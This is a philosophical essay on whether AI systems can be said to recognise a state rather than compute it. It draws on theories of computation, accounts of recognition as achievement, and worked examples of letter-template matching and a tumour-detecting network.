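# Recognition and calculation in AI systems: whether a machine can be said to recognise a state rather than compute it

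## What do "recognise" and "calculate" mean?

Recognition and calculation are two ways of arriving at an answer. Somebody who has learned the multiplication table knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56. The same person has to work out 347 × 86 in steps, for example by adding 6 × 347 (2,082) to 80 × 347 (27,760) to get 29,842. A language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give either answer. The answer alone doesn't show whether the program did what the person does with 7 × 8, what the person does with 347 × 86, or something unlike both.

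People already say that AI systems "recognise" things. A phone "recognises" its owner's face, a chess program "recognises" a lost position, and a chatbot that warns it may be wrong is said to "recognise" its own uncertainty. In each case, the system can be right or wrong about some condition, such as whose face it is, who is losing or how uncertain the answer is. We can call that condition the *state*. The value of 347 × 86 is also a state. An obvious objection to asking whether a machine recognises a state or computes it is that digital computers compute everything they do. The strength of this objection depends on what the words mean, and "recognise" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

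One symptom of the confusion is that people use the idea of recognition both to belittle and to praise. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes a common argument in debates about language models, in which a model solves one version of a problem but fails on another with the same structure, and critics conclude that it was only matching patterns and never reasoning. Recognition is treated there as inferior to reasoning. But to say that a doctor recognised measles is to credit the doctor with knowing what the patient had. The critics are judging how the model reached its answer, while the doctor is praised for reaching the right one.

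### Recognition as a way of getting an answer

In the *process sense*, to recognise something is to reach an answer from its similarity to earlier cases, without deriving the answer step by step. Machine-learning researchers usually call this pattern recognition. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) describes it as mapping similar inputs to similar outputs. The answer can be wrong. Someone who mistakes a stranger for an old friend may have gone through the same process as someone who correctly identifies the friend.

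Remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 is close to *lookup*, a simpler process that fetches a stored answer for a given input, as a till fetches the price for a barcode. Recognition also works when there is no stored entry for the exact input, as when people recognise a friend with a new haircut, in bad light, from an angle they have never seen before.

*Calculation* is deriving an answer by a sequence of steps under a rule that covers every case of its kind. Long multiplication, for example, works for 347 × 86 and for pairs of numbers that no one has ever multiplied. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes how people calculated before there were machines for it. A person followed the directions in a book and changed marks by hand on a sheet of paper, which served as memory. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir (2006) uses the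 example of multiplying 345 by 872, in the head or with a pencil, and adds that the person is largely aware of the process and controls it. That is true of people, but the definition should not require awareness, because a pocket calculator would then not calculate, and the question about AI systems would be settled without examining any of them.

Another feature of calculation is that each step needs only the result of the one before. Nadgir and colleagues trained a small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 by naming an operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") and then writing out the resulting equation. Once the model has written 2x + 13 = 33, it no longer needs the earlier lines. Recognising a face is different, because the nose or the chin alone is rarely enough. Nadgir and colleagues argue on this basis that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning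 are two ends of one spectrum, and that a language model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to produce the next piece. If they are right, it will sometimes be accurate to say only that a system is mostly recognising or mostly calculating.

A process can need little context without following a general rule, though. Someone could solve an equation line by line by remembering what people usually do to lines that look similar. Calculation also relies on memory. It is hard to work out 347 × 86 on paper, for example, without knowing by heart that 6 × 7 is 42. A long calculation can therefore consist of short steps that the person or machine doing it recognises.

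Knowing a rule also does not show that someone has used it. People who can state how to tell even numbers from odd ones are slow to judge that 798 is even, and often call it odd. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Studdiford and Lupyan cite this result, from earlier work by Lupyan, as evidence that people match patterns too. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly argues that language models can explain the procedure for multiplication like a good tutor, yet multiply by retrieving patterns. This may or may not be true of a given model, but a fluent explanation of long multiplication does not refute it, because the claim is about how the model gets its answer.

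*Computation* is broader than calculation. It covers any process in which a mechanism systematically transforms something that carries information. Shagrir contrasts the mental calculation of 345 × 872 with what he calls cerebral computation. Scientists who describe the brain as a computer mean that computations underlie mental life in general, including dreaming, not that a dreamer is doing arithmetic. Computation also need not be digital. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out that large language models encode information as values along many continuous scales, rather than as the explicit symbols of a classical computer program. Theories differ over what counts as computation, but on most of them both recognition and calculation do.

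### Recognition as coming to know

The other meaning is the *success sense*, in which to recognise something is to come to know what it is. In this sense, a wrong identification does not count as recognition.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of words like "recognise" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He contrasted task verbs, such as "hunt", "treat" and "look", with achievement verbs, such as "find", "heal" and "see". Someone who uses an achievement verb asserts that something is true beyond the activity itself. To win a race, for example, a runner must run and also finish before the others. Ryle wrote that achievement verbs belong to "the vocabulary of the referee", not the player's. He also noticed that people use the achievement verb for the task when success looks likely, as when a doctor claims to be curing a patient who in the end does not recover. Something similar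 has plausibly happened with "face recognition", which engineers use as a name for what their software does whether or not it identifies the face correctly.

*Recognition* (Dietz, 2022), a philosophical study of the verb, uses linguistic evidence to show that "recognise" is an achievement verb, meaning that it marks the point at which a process ends. "Know" describes a lasting condition, so one can know for an hour that one is going to die. Nobody recognises for an hour that they have not drunk enough water, though they may recognise it several times in a week. People can build a house carefully and finish building it, but they do not carefully recognise that they are doing well, or finish recognising it. "Recognise" also implies truth and knowledge. It makes no sense to say that John recognised that the car was on fire when it was not, and it is nearly as odd to say that he recognises that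 Pluto is a dog but does not know it. Recognising that something is so is much the same as coming to know it.

Dietz distinguishes recognising that something is so from recognising an individual or a kind, and complains that the philosopher Alan Millar's account of how sight yields knowledge blurs the difference. John recognises an individual when he sees a car and realises that it is his own. An ornithologist who "recognises that bird" is usually recognising a kind, since she is naming the species of a bird she has never seen before. AI tasks include all three. A phone that unlocks for its owner has to pick out an individual, a program that labels a photograph "crow" has to pick out a kind, and a chess program's verdict on a position is a verdict that something is so. The differences matter because whether something counts as recognition depends more on how the answer was reached in some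 of these cases than in others. A diner who adds up the bill can recognise *that* the waiter has overcharged, even though she got there by calculating, but recognising an individual leaves less room for calculation.

Dietz holds that recognising an individual requires matching what is in front of you to a stored representation of the same individual. Someone who looks out of two windows and realises that both look onto the same ship has identified the ship seen through one with the ship seen through the other, but has not recognised it. The match must also be correct, and Dietz argues that even a correct match is not enough. In an example called the Cage Game, Maria faces four dimly lit cages, one holding her husband and the others holding men of similar height, weight and appearance. She can see no difference that helps, chooses the second cage on a hunch, and happens to be right. It would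 be a stretch to say that she recognised him.

In a second version, Maria has a good reason for her belief. A trick of the light makes her husband's cream shirt, and only his, look the shade of pink that dominates his wardrobe. Maria points and says with confidence that the man is her husband. Her belief is true, and it is reasonable given how things look to her, but she has not recognised him, because the pink that convinced her was not really there. Dietz concludes that recognising an individual takes knowledge, and that a true and reasonable belief is not enough.

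Knowing who someone is does not suffice for recognition either. John, who is short-sighted, sees a blurred figure in the distance, and a friend tells him that it is the person who served him pizza yesterday. John now knows who it is, but he would rightly not say that he recognises the person, because he learned it from his friend and did not match the figure to a memory himself. Dietz tentatively suggests that a distinct memory system, which psychologists call recognition memory, has to do the matching. So with individuals the two senses are not wholly separate, because the success counts as recognition only if it came about in roughly the right way.

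Atkins (2025), in *Does Recognition Require Knowledge?*, agrees about Maria but denies that the missing ingredient is knowledge. He uses a counterexample from the television series *The Simpsons*, in which Krusty the Clown has apparently died in a plane crash and Bart then sees him in the street, looking the same as ever. Bart feels a rush of joy. But he mistakenly seems to remember that Krusty has a twin, so he suspends judgement. Bart doesn't believe that the man is Krusty, and so can hardly know it, yet it seems right that he has recognised him. Atkins proposes that recognition requires only a correct match that does not depend on luck. The case is a good one, though a defender of Dietz could reply that Bart has only *almost* recognised Krusty. Both views rule out lucky guesses, but they differ about machines. On Dietz's view a program that knows nothing cannot recognise anyone, while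 on Atkins's view a program with no beliefs might still do so if its matches are reliable.

### What goes on in a language model

Most current AI systems, including language models, are *neural networks*, which are programs made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A *forward pass* is one run of an input through the layers, from first to last.

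*Training*, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the process in detail. The program runs a batch of examples through the network in a forward pass and measures how far the output is from the right answer. A backward pass then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the network gives good answers, often to inputs that were not among the examples, although no one has specified how it should produce them.

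A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and, layer by layer, blends in information from the earlier text. The list for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the example of "I like", after which the probabilities might be 0.3 for "AI", 0.2 for "eat" and 0.1 for "study". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete.

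Training adjusts a model's weights to make 56 the likely continuation of "7 × 8 =". A stored fact would do this, and so would a procedure for multiplying or perhaps some unfamiliar mixture of the two. The training task does not discriminate between them. If the model prints the larger product, 29,842, straight away, it has only a few forward passes in which to produce it, and each pass runs through the same number of layers however hard the sum is. But it can also write out intermediate steps first, a *chain of thought*, and Keller and Eisenmann note that developers now train "reasoning" models to do this before they respond. We can therefore look for calculation both in the layers within a pass and in the text that builds up between passes, and the same model might calculate in one but not the other.

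A forward pass consists of multiplying and adding, but that doesn't show that the network calculates in the sense of working out 347 times 86. A network performs millions of multiplications to label a photograph of a crow, and no one would say that it identified the crow by long multiplication.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether a machine can recognise a state is really three questions.

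1. Is recognising a kind of computing, or is it something else? This one is about concepts, and tests on a particular model will not settle it by themselves.
2. Which process does a given system use on a given task? This is a matter of fact about the system, and the answer may differ between 7 × 8 and 347 × 86 even within one model.
3. Does the system's output deserve the success word? That depends on whether the output is right, on whether it is right by luck, and, if Dietz has the better of the argument with Atkins, on whether the system can know anything.

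Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a face-matching program may recognise a face in the process sense and still identify the wrong person.

*Recognizing internal states in AI* (2025) merges them. In the study, 11 AI systems chose among descriptions of their own internal processing. They agreed 97% of the time and unanimously rejected descriptions that the experimenters had deliberately made false, which the study concludes "points to genuine recognition". The agreement doesn't establish how each system made its choice or whether the chosen descriptions are true of the systems. The rejection of the false descriptions is slightly stronger evidence, but models trained on much the same writing about how language models work could have managed that too, without drawing on anything inside themselves. They would then be like John with the pizza server, who has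 the right answer because somebody told him.

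## Is recognising something other than computing?

Most people would agree that a laptop computes and a rock doesn't, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain the difference. The explanation matters here because someone who says that a phone "recognises a face and doesn't compute it" assumes that a machine can recognise something without computing.

### What makes a process a computation

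The modern theory of computation began as an analysis of how people calculate. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing broke down the work a person does on paper, when following a fixed method, into steps so small that a very simple machine could perform them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes this imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, which hold symbols from a finite alphabet, and a scanner that is always in one of finitely many states. The scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell to the left or right. A finite table determines each step from the symbol in front of the scanner and its current state alone. Turing argued that such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure on symbols that a person can, and nearly everyone since has agreed.

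Turing's theory describes procedures but doesn't specify which physical objects carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one of the earliest answers to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On this *mapping account*, an object performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the states of the computation so that changes in one mirror changes in the other.

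Such pairings are too easy to find. A circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in, runs 0, 1, 0, 1. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock has performed the same computation as the circuit. Putnam himself later generalised the point, arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every simple abstract machine that has no inputs or outputs. If he is right, saying that a phone computes does not distinguish it from a table.

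Most philosophers have responded by restricting which pairings of physical and computational states count. One restriction is that the pairing must also hold for what would have happened in other conditions. The circuit turns 0 into 1 at any time of day, but a rock at temperature T in the evening will cool down. Another is that each state must cause the next, but the rock warms because of the sun, not because of its earlier temperature. In 2024, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed that we should learn no more about the course of the computation from a physical state than from the 0 or 1 it stands for. The rock fails this test too, because we can tell from its temperature whether it is at the first 0 or the second.

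Some philosophers who accept the causal restriction, including David Chalmers, still think that everything computes something. This is much less damaging than Putnam's result. A rock and a laptop would both compute, but they would perform very different computations, which would explain why only the laptop can calculate taxes.

Others deny that the rock computes at all. On the *semantic account*, computing is processing representations, or in Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends a version with three conditions. The system must implement some formal structure, some of its physical quantities must represent things, and relations among those things must be mirrored by relations inside the system. Stomachs and hurricanes don't qualify because they represent nothing. A common objection is that the mathematical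 theory of computation includes no notion of representation, and a Turing machine that shuffles meaningless letters is still computing.

The *mechanistic account*, which Piccinini has done most to develop, defines computation without appealing to representation. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing variables according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the variables are physically made of. An adding machine, for example, could use voltages, cogs or water pressure. The account also explains mistakes well. If a faulty calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, it has *miscomputed* the product, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed something else.

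A phone that matches faces passes all these tests. Its engineers built it so that each state reliably causes the next, its numbers stand for the brightness of points in an image, and its circuits' function is to transform those numbers by rule. The accounts disagree about whether rocks, stomachs and brains compute, but they all treat ordinary digital computers as clear cases of computing.

### A letter found by arithmetic

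Recognising can itself consist of computing, as a small example shows. Suppose a program has to decide whether a smudged mark on a 3 × 3 grid is an L or a T. It has a template for each letter, with 1 for every square that should be dark and 0 for every square that should be light. The program receives the mark as nine numbers, one per square, between 0 (white) and 1 (black).

| Row | L template | T template | Smudged mark |
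|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Middle | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 |

The program multiplies each number in the mark by the number in the same place in the L template, then adds up the results. The 0s remove four of the squares, which leaves 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.6. The T template gives 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.0 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. Each template has five dark squares, so the totals can be compared fairly, and the program answers "L" because its total is higher.

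This is a very crude kind of recognition in the process sense, because the program gets its answer from how closely the mark resembles a stored pattern. But the resemblance is a number, and the program reaches its answer through 18 multiplications, 16 additions and one comparison. For this program, "looks more like an L than a T" just means that 3.6 is greater than 2.1. There is no separate act of noticing the likeness, either before the arithmetic or in addition to it.

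The program calculated the scores, not the letter. Long multiplication gives the right product whenever it is done correctly, but the program can score correctly and still get the letter wrong. Suppose somebody draws a small L in the top right corner by filling in the top middle square, the centre square and the square to the right of the centre. The L template scores 0 and the T template scores 2, so the program wrongly answers "T" even though its arithmetic is correct.

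A neural network is less crude than this, but it still only does arithmetic. Its weights can be negative, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so it can classify a letter correctly even when the letter is in an unusual place.

### Marr's three levels

Recognising still differs from calculating even if everything that happens on the chip is arithmetic. A distinction from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, helps to explain why. In 1982 he proposed that we can describe an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

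Three different programs could be used to tell Ls from Ts. One scores templates, as above. Another works only on grids in pure black and white, and looks up the answer in a table of all 512 possible grids. The third looks for a vertical stroke with a foot at its lower right end, anywhere on the grid. In hardware, all three consist of voltages switching in the same kinds of circuit, and an engineer who could see only the voltages might struggle to tell which program was running. But their procedures differ, and so can their answers. The third program, for example, correctly identifies the small L that the template program gets wrong.

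Answering from the table doesn't clearly avoid computing, because a chip still uses logic circuits to get from nine inputs to the correct row. Shagrir lists lookup tables among the unclear cases in his earlier paper on why we view the brain as a computer.

A system can also have several correct descriptions between the problem and the hardware, so we have to be careful about calling any one of them "the" procedure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks that can be implemented in many ways. A method called Adam is more specific because it fixes a schedule for the adjustments. Similarly, "it multiplies and adds" is too general to distinguish a network that answers 36 + 59 from its likeness to sums in the training examples from one that adds the units and carries the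 1.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a similar contrast. Training gives a basic deep network a large set of dispositions to produce certain outputs for certain inputs, and Shea thinks this is a good model of how people do some tasks without deliberating. Newer additions to such networks reveal what he calls two fundamentally different styles of computation. I think the contrast between recognising and calculating is also one between styles of computation.

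### What people do and what their brains do

People who contrast recognising with computing are often thinking of their own experience, such as spotting a friend across the street without doing any sums. Shagrir's distinction between mental calculation and cerebral computation shows why this experience is weak evidence about computing. Calculating contrasts with other mental activities, such as falling in love, while the brain's computing contrasts with other physical processes, such as digestion or a washing machine's cycle. So a person can recognise a friend without calculating anything, even if their brain computed who it was.

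Shagrir's main example is reaching for an object. The image of a cup on the retina shows where the cup is relative to the direction of gaze, but the eyes move, so the brain must also account for where they point. If they point 20° to the right and the cup appears 5° to the left of the centre of gaze, the cup is 15° to the right of straight ahead. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from cells in a region of monkeys' brains that seems to help with this problem. About 15% of the cells responded to eye position only and 21% to position on the retina only, while 57% combined the two.

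David Zipser and Andersen then trained a small neural network to find the target's position relative to the head. It had 64 input units for the image and 32 for the position of the eyes, and the units in its middle layer came to combine the two kinds of information much as the monkeys' cells did. Neuroscientists find it useful to say that the brain computes a cup's position, even though people don't add up angles to pick one up. Describing it as computation explains how the brain gets from the information it has to the information it needs.

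### Theories on which minds do not compute

Some philosophers and psychologists reject this view of brains. Their position might seem to support the claim that a machine recognises rather than computes.

The psychologist James Gibson held that perception is *direct*. As someone walks towards a door, its image expands outwards from the point they are heading for. Gibson argued that such patterns in the light already specify the surroundings, so an animal that moves about can pick them up and doesn't need to construct a description of the world by inference. Marr replied that Gibson had underestimated how hard these patterns are to detect, and that detecting them is itself an information-processing problem.

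Gibson's approach still has defenders. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* argues that digital computation is not the only way to understand the mind, and that comparing the brain to a computer may be another case of comparing it to the most advanced technology of the day. It quotes the philosopher John Searle's remark that earlier thinkers had likened the brain to mills, catapults and hydraulic systems. This is a fair warning about brains, but a phone is literally a computer. However animals perceive, the phone's face-matching program has to transform the grid of numbers it receives from the camera.

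The philosopher Tim van Gelder asked in 1995 "what might cognition be, if not computation", a question that *Cognition Without Neural Representation* has since taken up. Van Gelder answered that minds are *dynamical systems*, in which several quantities continually influence one another as they change over time. The standard example is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. The governor does this without the steps a computer might take of measuring the speed, comparing it with the target and working out a correction.

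Recognising a face could be like this, with activity in the brain settling into a stable pattern as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. A neural network in software shares one of the features that van Gelder considered important, which is that the distance between two values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, can affect what happens next. In a Turing machine, two symbols are either the same or different, and the distance between them has no effect. But van Gelder's hypothesis was about people and other animals, and he took no position on artificial cognition in digital computers. He also accepted that dynamical systems can compute in a broad sense, but denied that minds are *digital* computers, which the chip in a phone plainly is.

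In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued that computation is not a physical feature of anything. Mass and voltage are physical features, but a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of molecular movements in it must match the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but this wouldn't meet his main objection, because the 0s and 1s would still depend on an observer.

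Searle argues that a person doing long division really follows rules, because they consciously go through the steps and this explains their answer, while a machine only behaves as if it were following rules. Wittgenstein had also raised this doubt about calculating machines. Searle explains seeing differently. When he sees a car coming towards him, light sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a conscious visual experience. A computer model of vision would end by printing a sentence about a car rather than in that experience.

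If Searle is right, a person can recognise a car without the brain itself computing anything. But his argument does not support saying the same of a phone. He holds that commercial computers do compute relative to their users, who supply the interpretation. Without users, a phone would be only an electronic circuit, and calling what it does "recognition" would need an interpretation just as much as calling it "computation".

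Shagrir agrees that describing something as a computer reflects our interests, but he rejects the argument's conclusion. Once we have chosen such a description, it can still be true or false. For example, we can choose to treat certain voltages in a phone as brightness values, but that choice doesn't determine whether the phone compares them with a stored face.

Piccinini comes closest to supporting the claim, because he wrote specifically about neural networks. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini (2008) argued that many networks compute, some classically and others non-classically, but that some don't compute at all. He thought that brains might well be among those that don't. If some networks don't compute, perhaps a face-recognition network is one of them.

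One problem with this suggestion is that Piccinini's view of computation changed. In work from the same period, he defined it as producing strings of digits from other strings of digits by a general rule, and brains may not use digits. He later applied that definition only to digital computation. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), he and Sonya Bahar argued that neural processes are computations in a generic sense, though neither digital nor analogue.

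The other problem is that Piccinini's list of networks that compute in the classical way includes ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates. A phone's software runs on one of these. In *Connectionist Computation*, Piccinini also argues that neural networks can compute without executing programs. The lack of a written rule for identifying the phone's owner doesn't show that there is no computation, though it may be part of why people say that neural networks don't compute.

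A chip that simulates a network differs from a weather program that simulates a storm. The program computes and the storm does not, but a real storm exists outside the computer, with its own wind and rain. The network in a phone is not usually a model of some other network that does the recognising elsewhere. The phone unlocks because of the numbers the chip works out, so the comparison does not support the claim that the chip computes while the network simply recognises. Even if engineers had copied the network from a human brain, and that brain didn't compute, the copy would still compute.

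### What analogue hardware would change

An *analogue* device, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of digits, could also do the letter task. Nine voltages represent the brightness of the nine squares. Each voltage is connected to two wires, one for each letter, through components that conduct where that letter's template has a 1 and block current where it has a 0. The current through each component is the voltage multiplied by how well the component conducts, and currents that meet in a wire add together. With suitable units, a current of 3.6 flows in the L wire and 2.1 in the T wire. A circuit that detects the larger current gives the answer, L.

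Electricity in such a circuit does the multiplying and adding through its physical behaviour, and no part of the device manipulates symbols one at a time. The device would also be less exact, since heat or worn components might turn 3.6 into 3.5, which could matter when two letters score almost the same. It would be accurate to say that this device recognises an L and doesn't compute *digitally*.

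The device would still compute on the semantic account, because its voltages represent brightness, and on the mechanistic account, because its function is to apply a rule that could be carried out equally well with water pressure. Only someone who insisted that all computation requires strings of digits could say that it recognises letters without computing. That choice of definition would not make the device any better at reading. It would still answer "T" when shown the small L in the corner, as the digital program did.

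## Does a machine that gives the right label recognise anything?

A program that matches a smudged mark to a template recognises an L in the process sense. It is harder to say whether the program recognises an L in the success sense, which would mean coming to know what the letter is. Philosophers took up this question in the 1960s, when engineers were trying to build machines that could read.

### Sorting letters and recognising them

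Oliver Selfridge wrote in *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (1960) that computers could almost certainly think but "still cannot perceive". He had designed Pandemonium, one of the best-known letter-reading programs, which was made up of many small routines he called demons. Some detected features such as a crossbar or a curve, others each added up the evidence for one letter, and a final demon chose the letter with the most evidence. Eisenberg's 1965 magazine report, *A Jangling Noise of Words*, calls the program "somewhat of a dunce". It could identify the letters in "RAT" but not in "Rat".

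The philosopher Kenneth Sayre had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, where Selfridge influenced him. According to a short review of his book *Recognition* (1965), signed P. M., Sayre thought that machines' trouble with handwriting pointed to a confusion between recognition and classification. If recognising a letter is just putting it in the right class, a machine that sorts marks into 26 classes is the obvious thing to build. Sayre analysed how the words are ordinarily used to separate the two ideas, then speculated about how to design a machine that would do better.

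Recognising something requires identifying it correctly, whereas a clerk can classify a form wrongly. Sorting can also succeed without recognition. A postal worker who has never learned Greek could use a chart of shapes to put every θ in one tray and every φ in another without knowing what letter either is.

So Sayre may well have been right about the words, but it doesn't follow that confusing recognition with classification held the engineers back. His own group at the University of Notre Dame worked for years on joined-up handwriting, and by 1973 it had a more successful system than any other then available. A designer who never confuses the two still has to solve the problem now known as Sayre's paradox, which is that a reader can't identify the letters in a joined-up word without knowing where each one ends, and can't tell where each one ends without identifying them. "Minimum", for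 example, can look like fifteen identical strokes.

Classifiers also became much more accurate while remaining classifiers. *A template-matching pandemonium recognizes unconstrained handwritten characters with high accuracy* (Larsen and Bundesen, 1996) describes a descendant of Selfridge's program in which each demon measures how well the input matches its pattern, and the program weighs the results. Its accuracy doesn't refute Sayre's claim about the words, because the postal worker's sorting was accurate too.

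### A machine that fills in the gaps

The philosopher R. J. Nelson took the opposite side in "On Mechanical Recognition" (1976). Heffernan (1978), in *Some Doubts About "Turing Machine Arguments"*, quotes the view Nelson attacked. On that view, people recognise things by relying on context, grasping wholes and filling in missing parts from what they expect, so no one could program a computer to recognise every pattern.

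Nelson set out to prove that machines can do four things that seem to need this kind of grasp:

1. find different patterns in the same material, as people can see one drawing as a duck or as a rabbit
2. find the same pattern in materials that have nothing in common, as people hear one tune in two keys
3. recognise a pattern when parts of it are missing or unclear
4. recognise "family resemblances", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that overlapping similarities connect all the things we call games, though no single feature belongs to every one

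A small example helps to illustrate his central idea, a machine that "knows" its own structure. Suppose a machine reads one letter at a time and accepts only the word RAT. It starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when it reads an R, to state 2 when it reads an A, and to state 3, the accepting state, when it reads a T. If the input is R, a blot and T, the machine gets stuck in state 1 because its table has no entry for blots.

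Now we give the machine a coded copy of its own table and a routine for consulting it. When the machine gets stuck at the blot, the routine finds that only an A leads from state 1 towards acceptance. The machine therefore treats the blot as an A, moves to state 2, reads the T and accepts the word. It has used an expectation to fill in a missing part, and every step was mechanical. If it also accepted ROT, the table would allow either an A or an O, and the machine would need other information, such as the rest of the sentence, to choose between them.

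Nelson later built a theory of mind on machines of this sort. David Israel (1985) explains in a review of *The Logic of Mind* that the theory joins a set of pattern-recognising devices to a central executive. Nelson called the results of pattern recognition "perceptual takings", as when someone takes a hat to be red. Because a taking can be wrong (the blot might be hiding a U), it is closer to recognition in the process sense than to coming to know.

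Nelson (1980), replying to Heffernan in *Turing Machine Arguments*, says his result shows that computers can "in principle" recognise the patterns that people can recognise. He notes that Heffernan questioned only the assumptions behind the four claims, not the claims or the arguments for them. Those assumptions matter, because someone who agrees with Sayre could accept that a machine can pick out every pattern that people can, but still say that it has only classified them.

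To answer this, Nelson needs the further premise that a system recognises something if its internal states play the same role as a person's. This is a form of *functionalism*, which Israel describes as a family of views on which its causal role makes a mental state what it is, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Nelson denied being a functionalist, but Israel was not convinced.

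### A network that finds tumours

Functionalism is easier to assess with a specific machine in mind. Suppose a hospital has a neural network that takes a scan of a patient's lungs and prints "tumour" or "no tumour". Its engineers trained it on thousands of scans that doctors had labelled. It prints "tumour" for a patient who has one.

It doesn't matter that the network has never processed an image of this tumour before, because its task is to recognise a kind of thing. Abid (2023) calls this *type-recognition* in *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*. Matching the tumour to the one on the same patient's scan from last year would mean recognising an individual tumour, and Dietz's requirement for a stored representation of it would then apply.

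Alan Millar gives one of the fullest accounts of what recognition takes beyond a correct label. Millar (2024), in *Recognitional Abilities and Knowing What One Sees*, holds that to recognise something as being a certain way is to come to know that it is that way by exercising a general ability to tell from appearances. Ian Phillips, in a review of Millar's *Knowing by Perceiving*, illustrates the details with Ximena, who can recognise a quetzal, a brightly coloured bird, by its look. She must be reliable in suitable conditions, such as good light with no decoys about. If a decoy fools her, she has failed to exercise her ability, rather than exercised it badly.

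But Ximena doesn't need a reason she could state. Millar thinks people can know something by recognising it, without basing the belief on any other belief. If he is right, the hospital network's inability to state reasons doesn't rule out that it recognises something.

A network can be right about most patients and still be unreliable when it reports a tumour. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 patients have a tumour, and the network prints "tumour" for 45 of them and also for 95 of the 950 healthy patients. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, but only 45 of its 140 "tumour" labels are correct, or about a third. We wouldn't say that a doctor with this record can recognise tumours. If the network instead mislabelled only five healthy patients, 45 of its 50 "tumour" labels would be correct, and we would have a much better reason to credit it with an ability.

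We also need to know what the network is able to do. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could also identify, almost perfectly, which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. If our network relies on marks left by the scanner used for the sickest patients, its correct labels are like Maria's belief about the man in the apparently pink shirt. To show that the network can detect tumours, its engineers would have to test it on scans without those marks.

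A network that passes such tests has a reliable, general ability, and a functionalist will say that this is what matters. But Millar explains recognition as the exercise of an ability to know, rather than as reliability, and he doesn't try to define that ability in simpler terms. Phillips wanted to hear more about why this explains anything. The functionalist can reasonably ask what a machine with the right reliability would still lack.

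### Having the concept of a tumour

Part of Millar's answer is that recognition requires concepts. Ximena can recognise a bird as a quetzal only if she has the concept of a quetzal, and the network may have no concept of a tumour. A medical student who learns to spot tumours also knows that they grow, that some spread, and that a surgeon may have to remove them. The network only prints one of two labels, so it can't connect its label to anything else.

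Functionalists can agree with this. If having a concept means having a state that plays a certain role, then a state with almost no role gives the network very little of the concept. A system that could also describe the tumour, predict its growth and change its diagnosis after a biopsy would have more of it. General-purpose AI models that accept images can already do much of this in words, so the objection applies far better to the hospital network than to machines in general.

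Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies deep learning, has argued that even networks trained to label images form real abstractions. His paper "Empiricism without Magic" (2018) starts with an old puzzle about how anyone gets a general idea from particular experiences. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". It is hard to see how a mind, or a network, could form such an idea by looking at particular triangles.

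Buckner's answer uses the structure of *convolutional* networks, a common design for processing images. A filter for a small pattern, such as an edge, moves across the whole image, and the network records the strength of its response at each point. The network then sets weak responses to zero and keeps only the strongest in each neighbourhood. If the responses at four neighbouring points are 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, it passes on 0.8, and it would pass on the same number if the edge moved to another of the four points. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, then with combinations of those. After enough layers, two tumours of different sizes in different parts of the lung can produce similar numbers, even if their images share almost no pixels.

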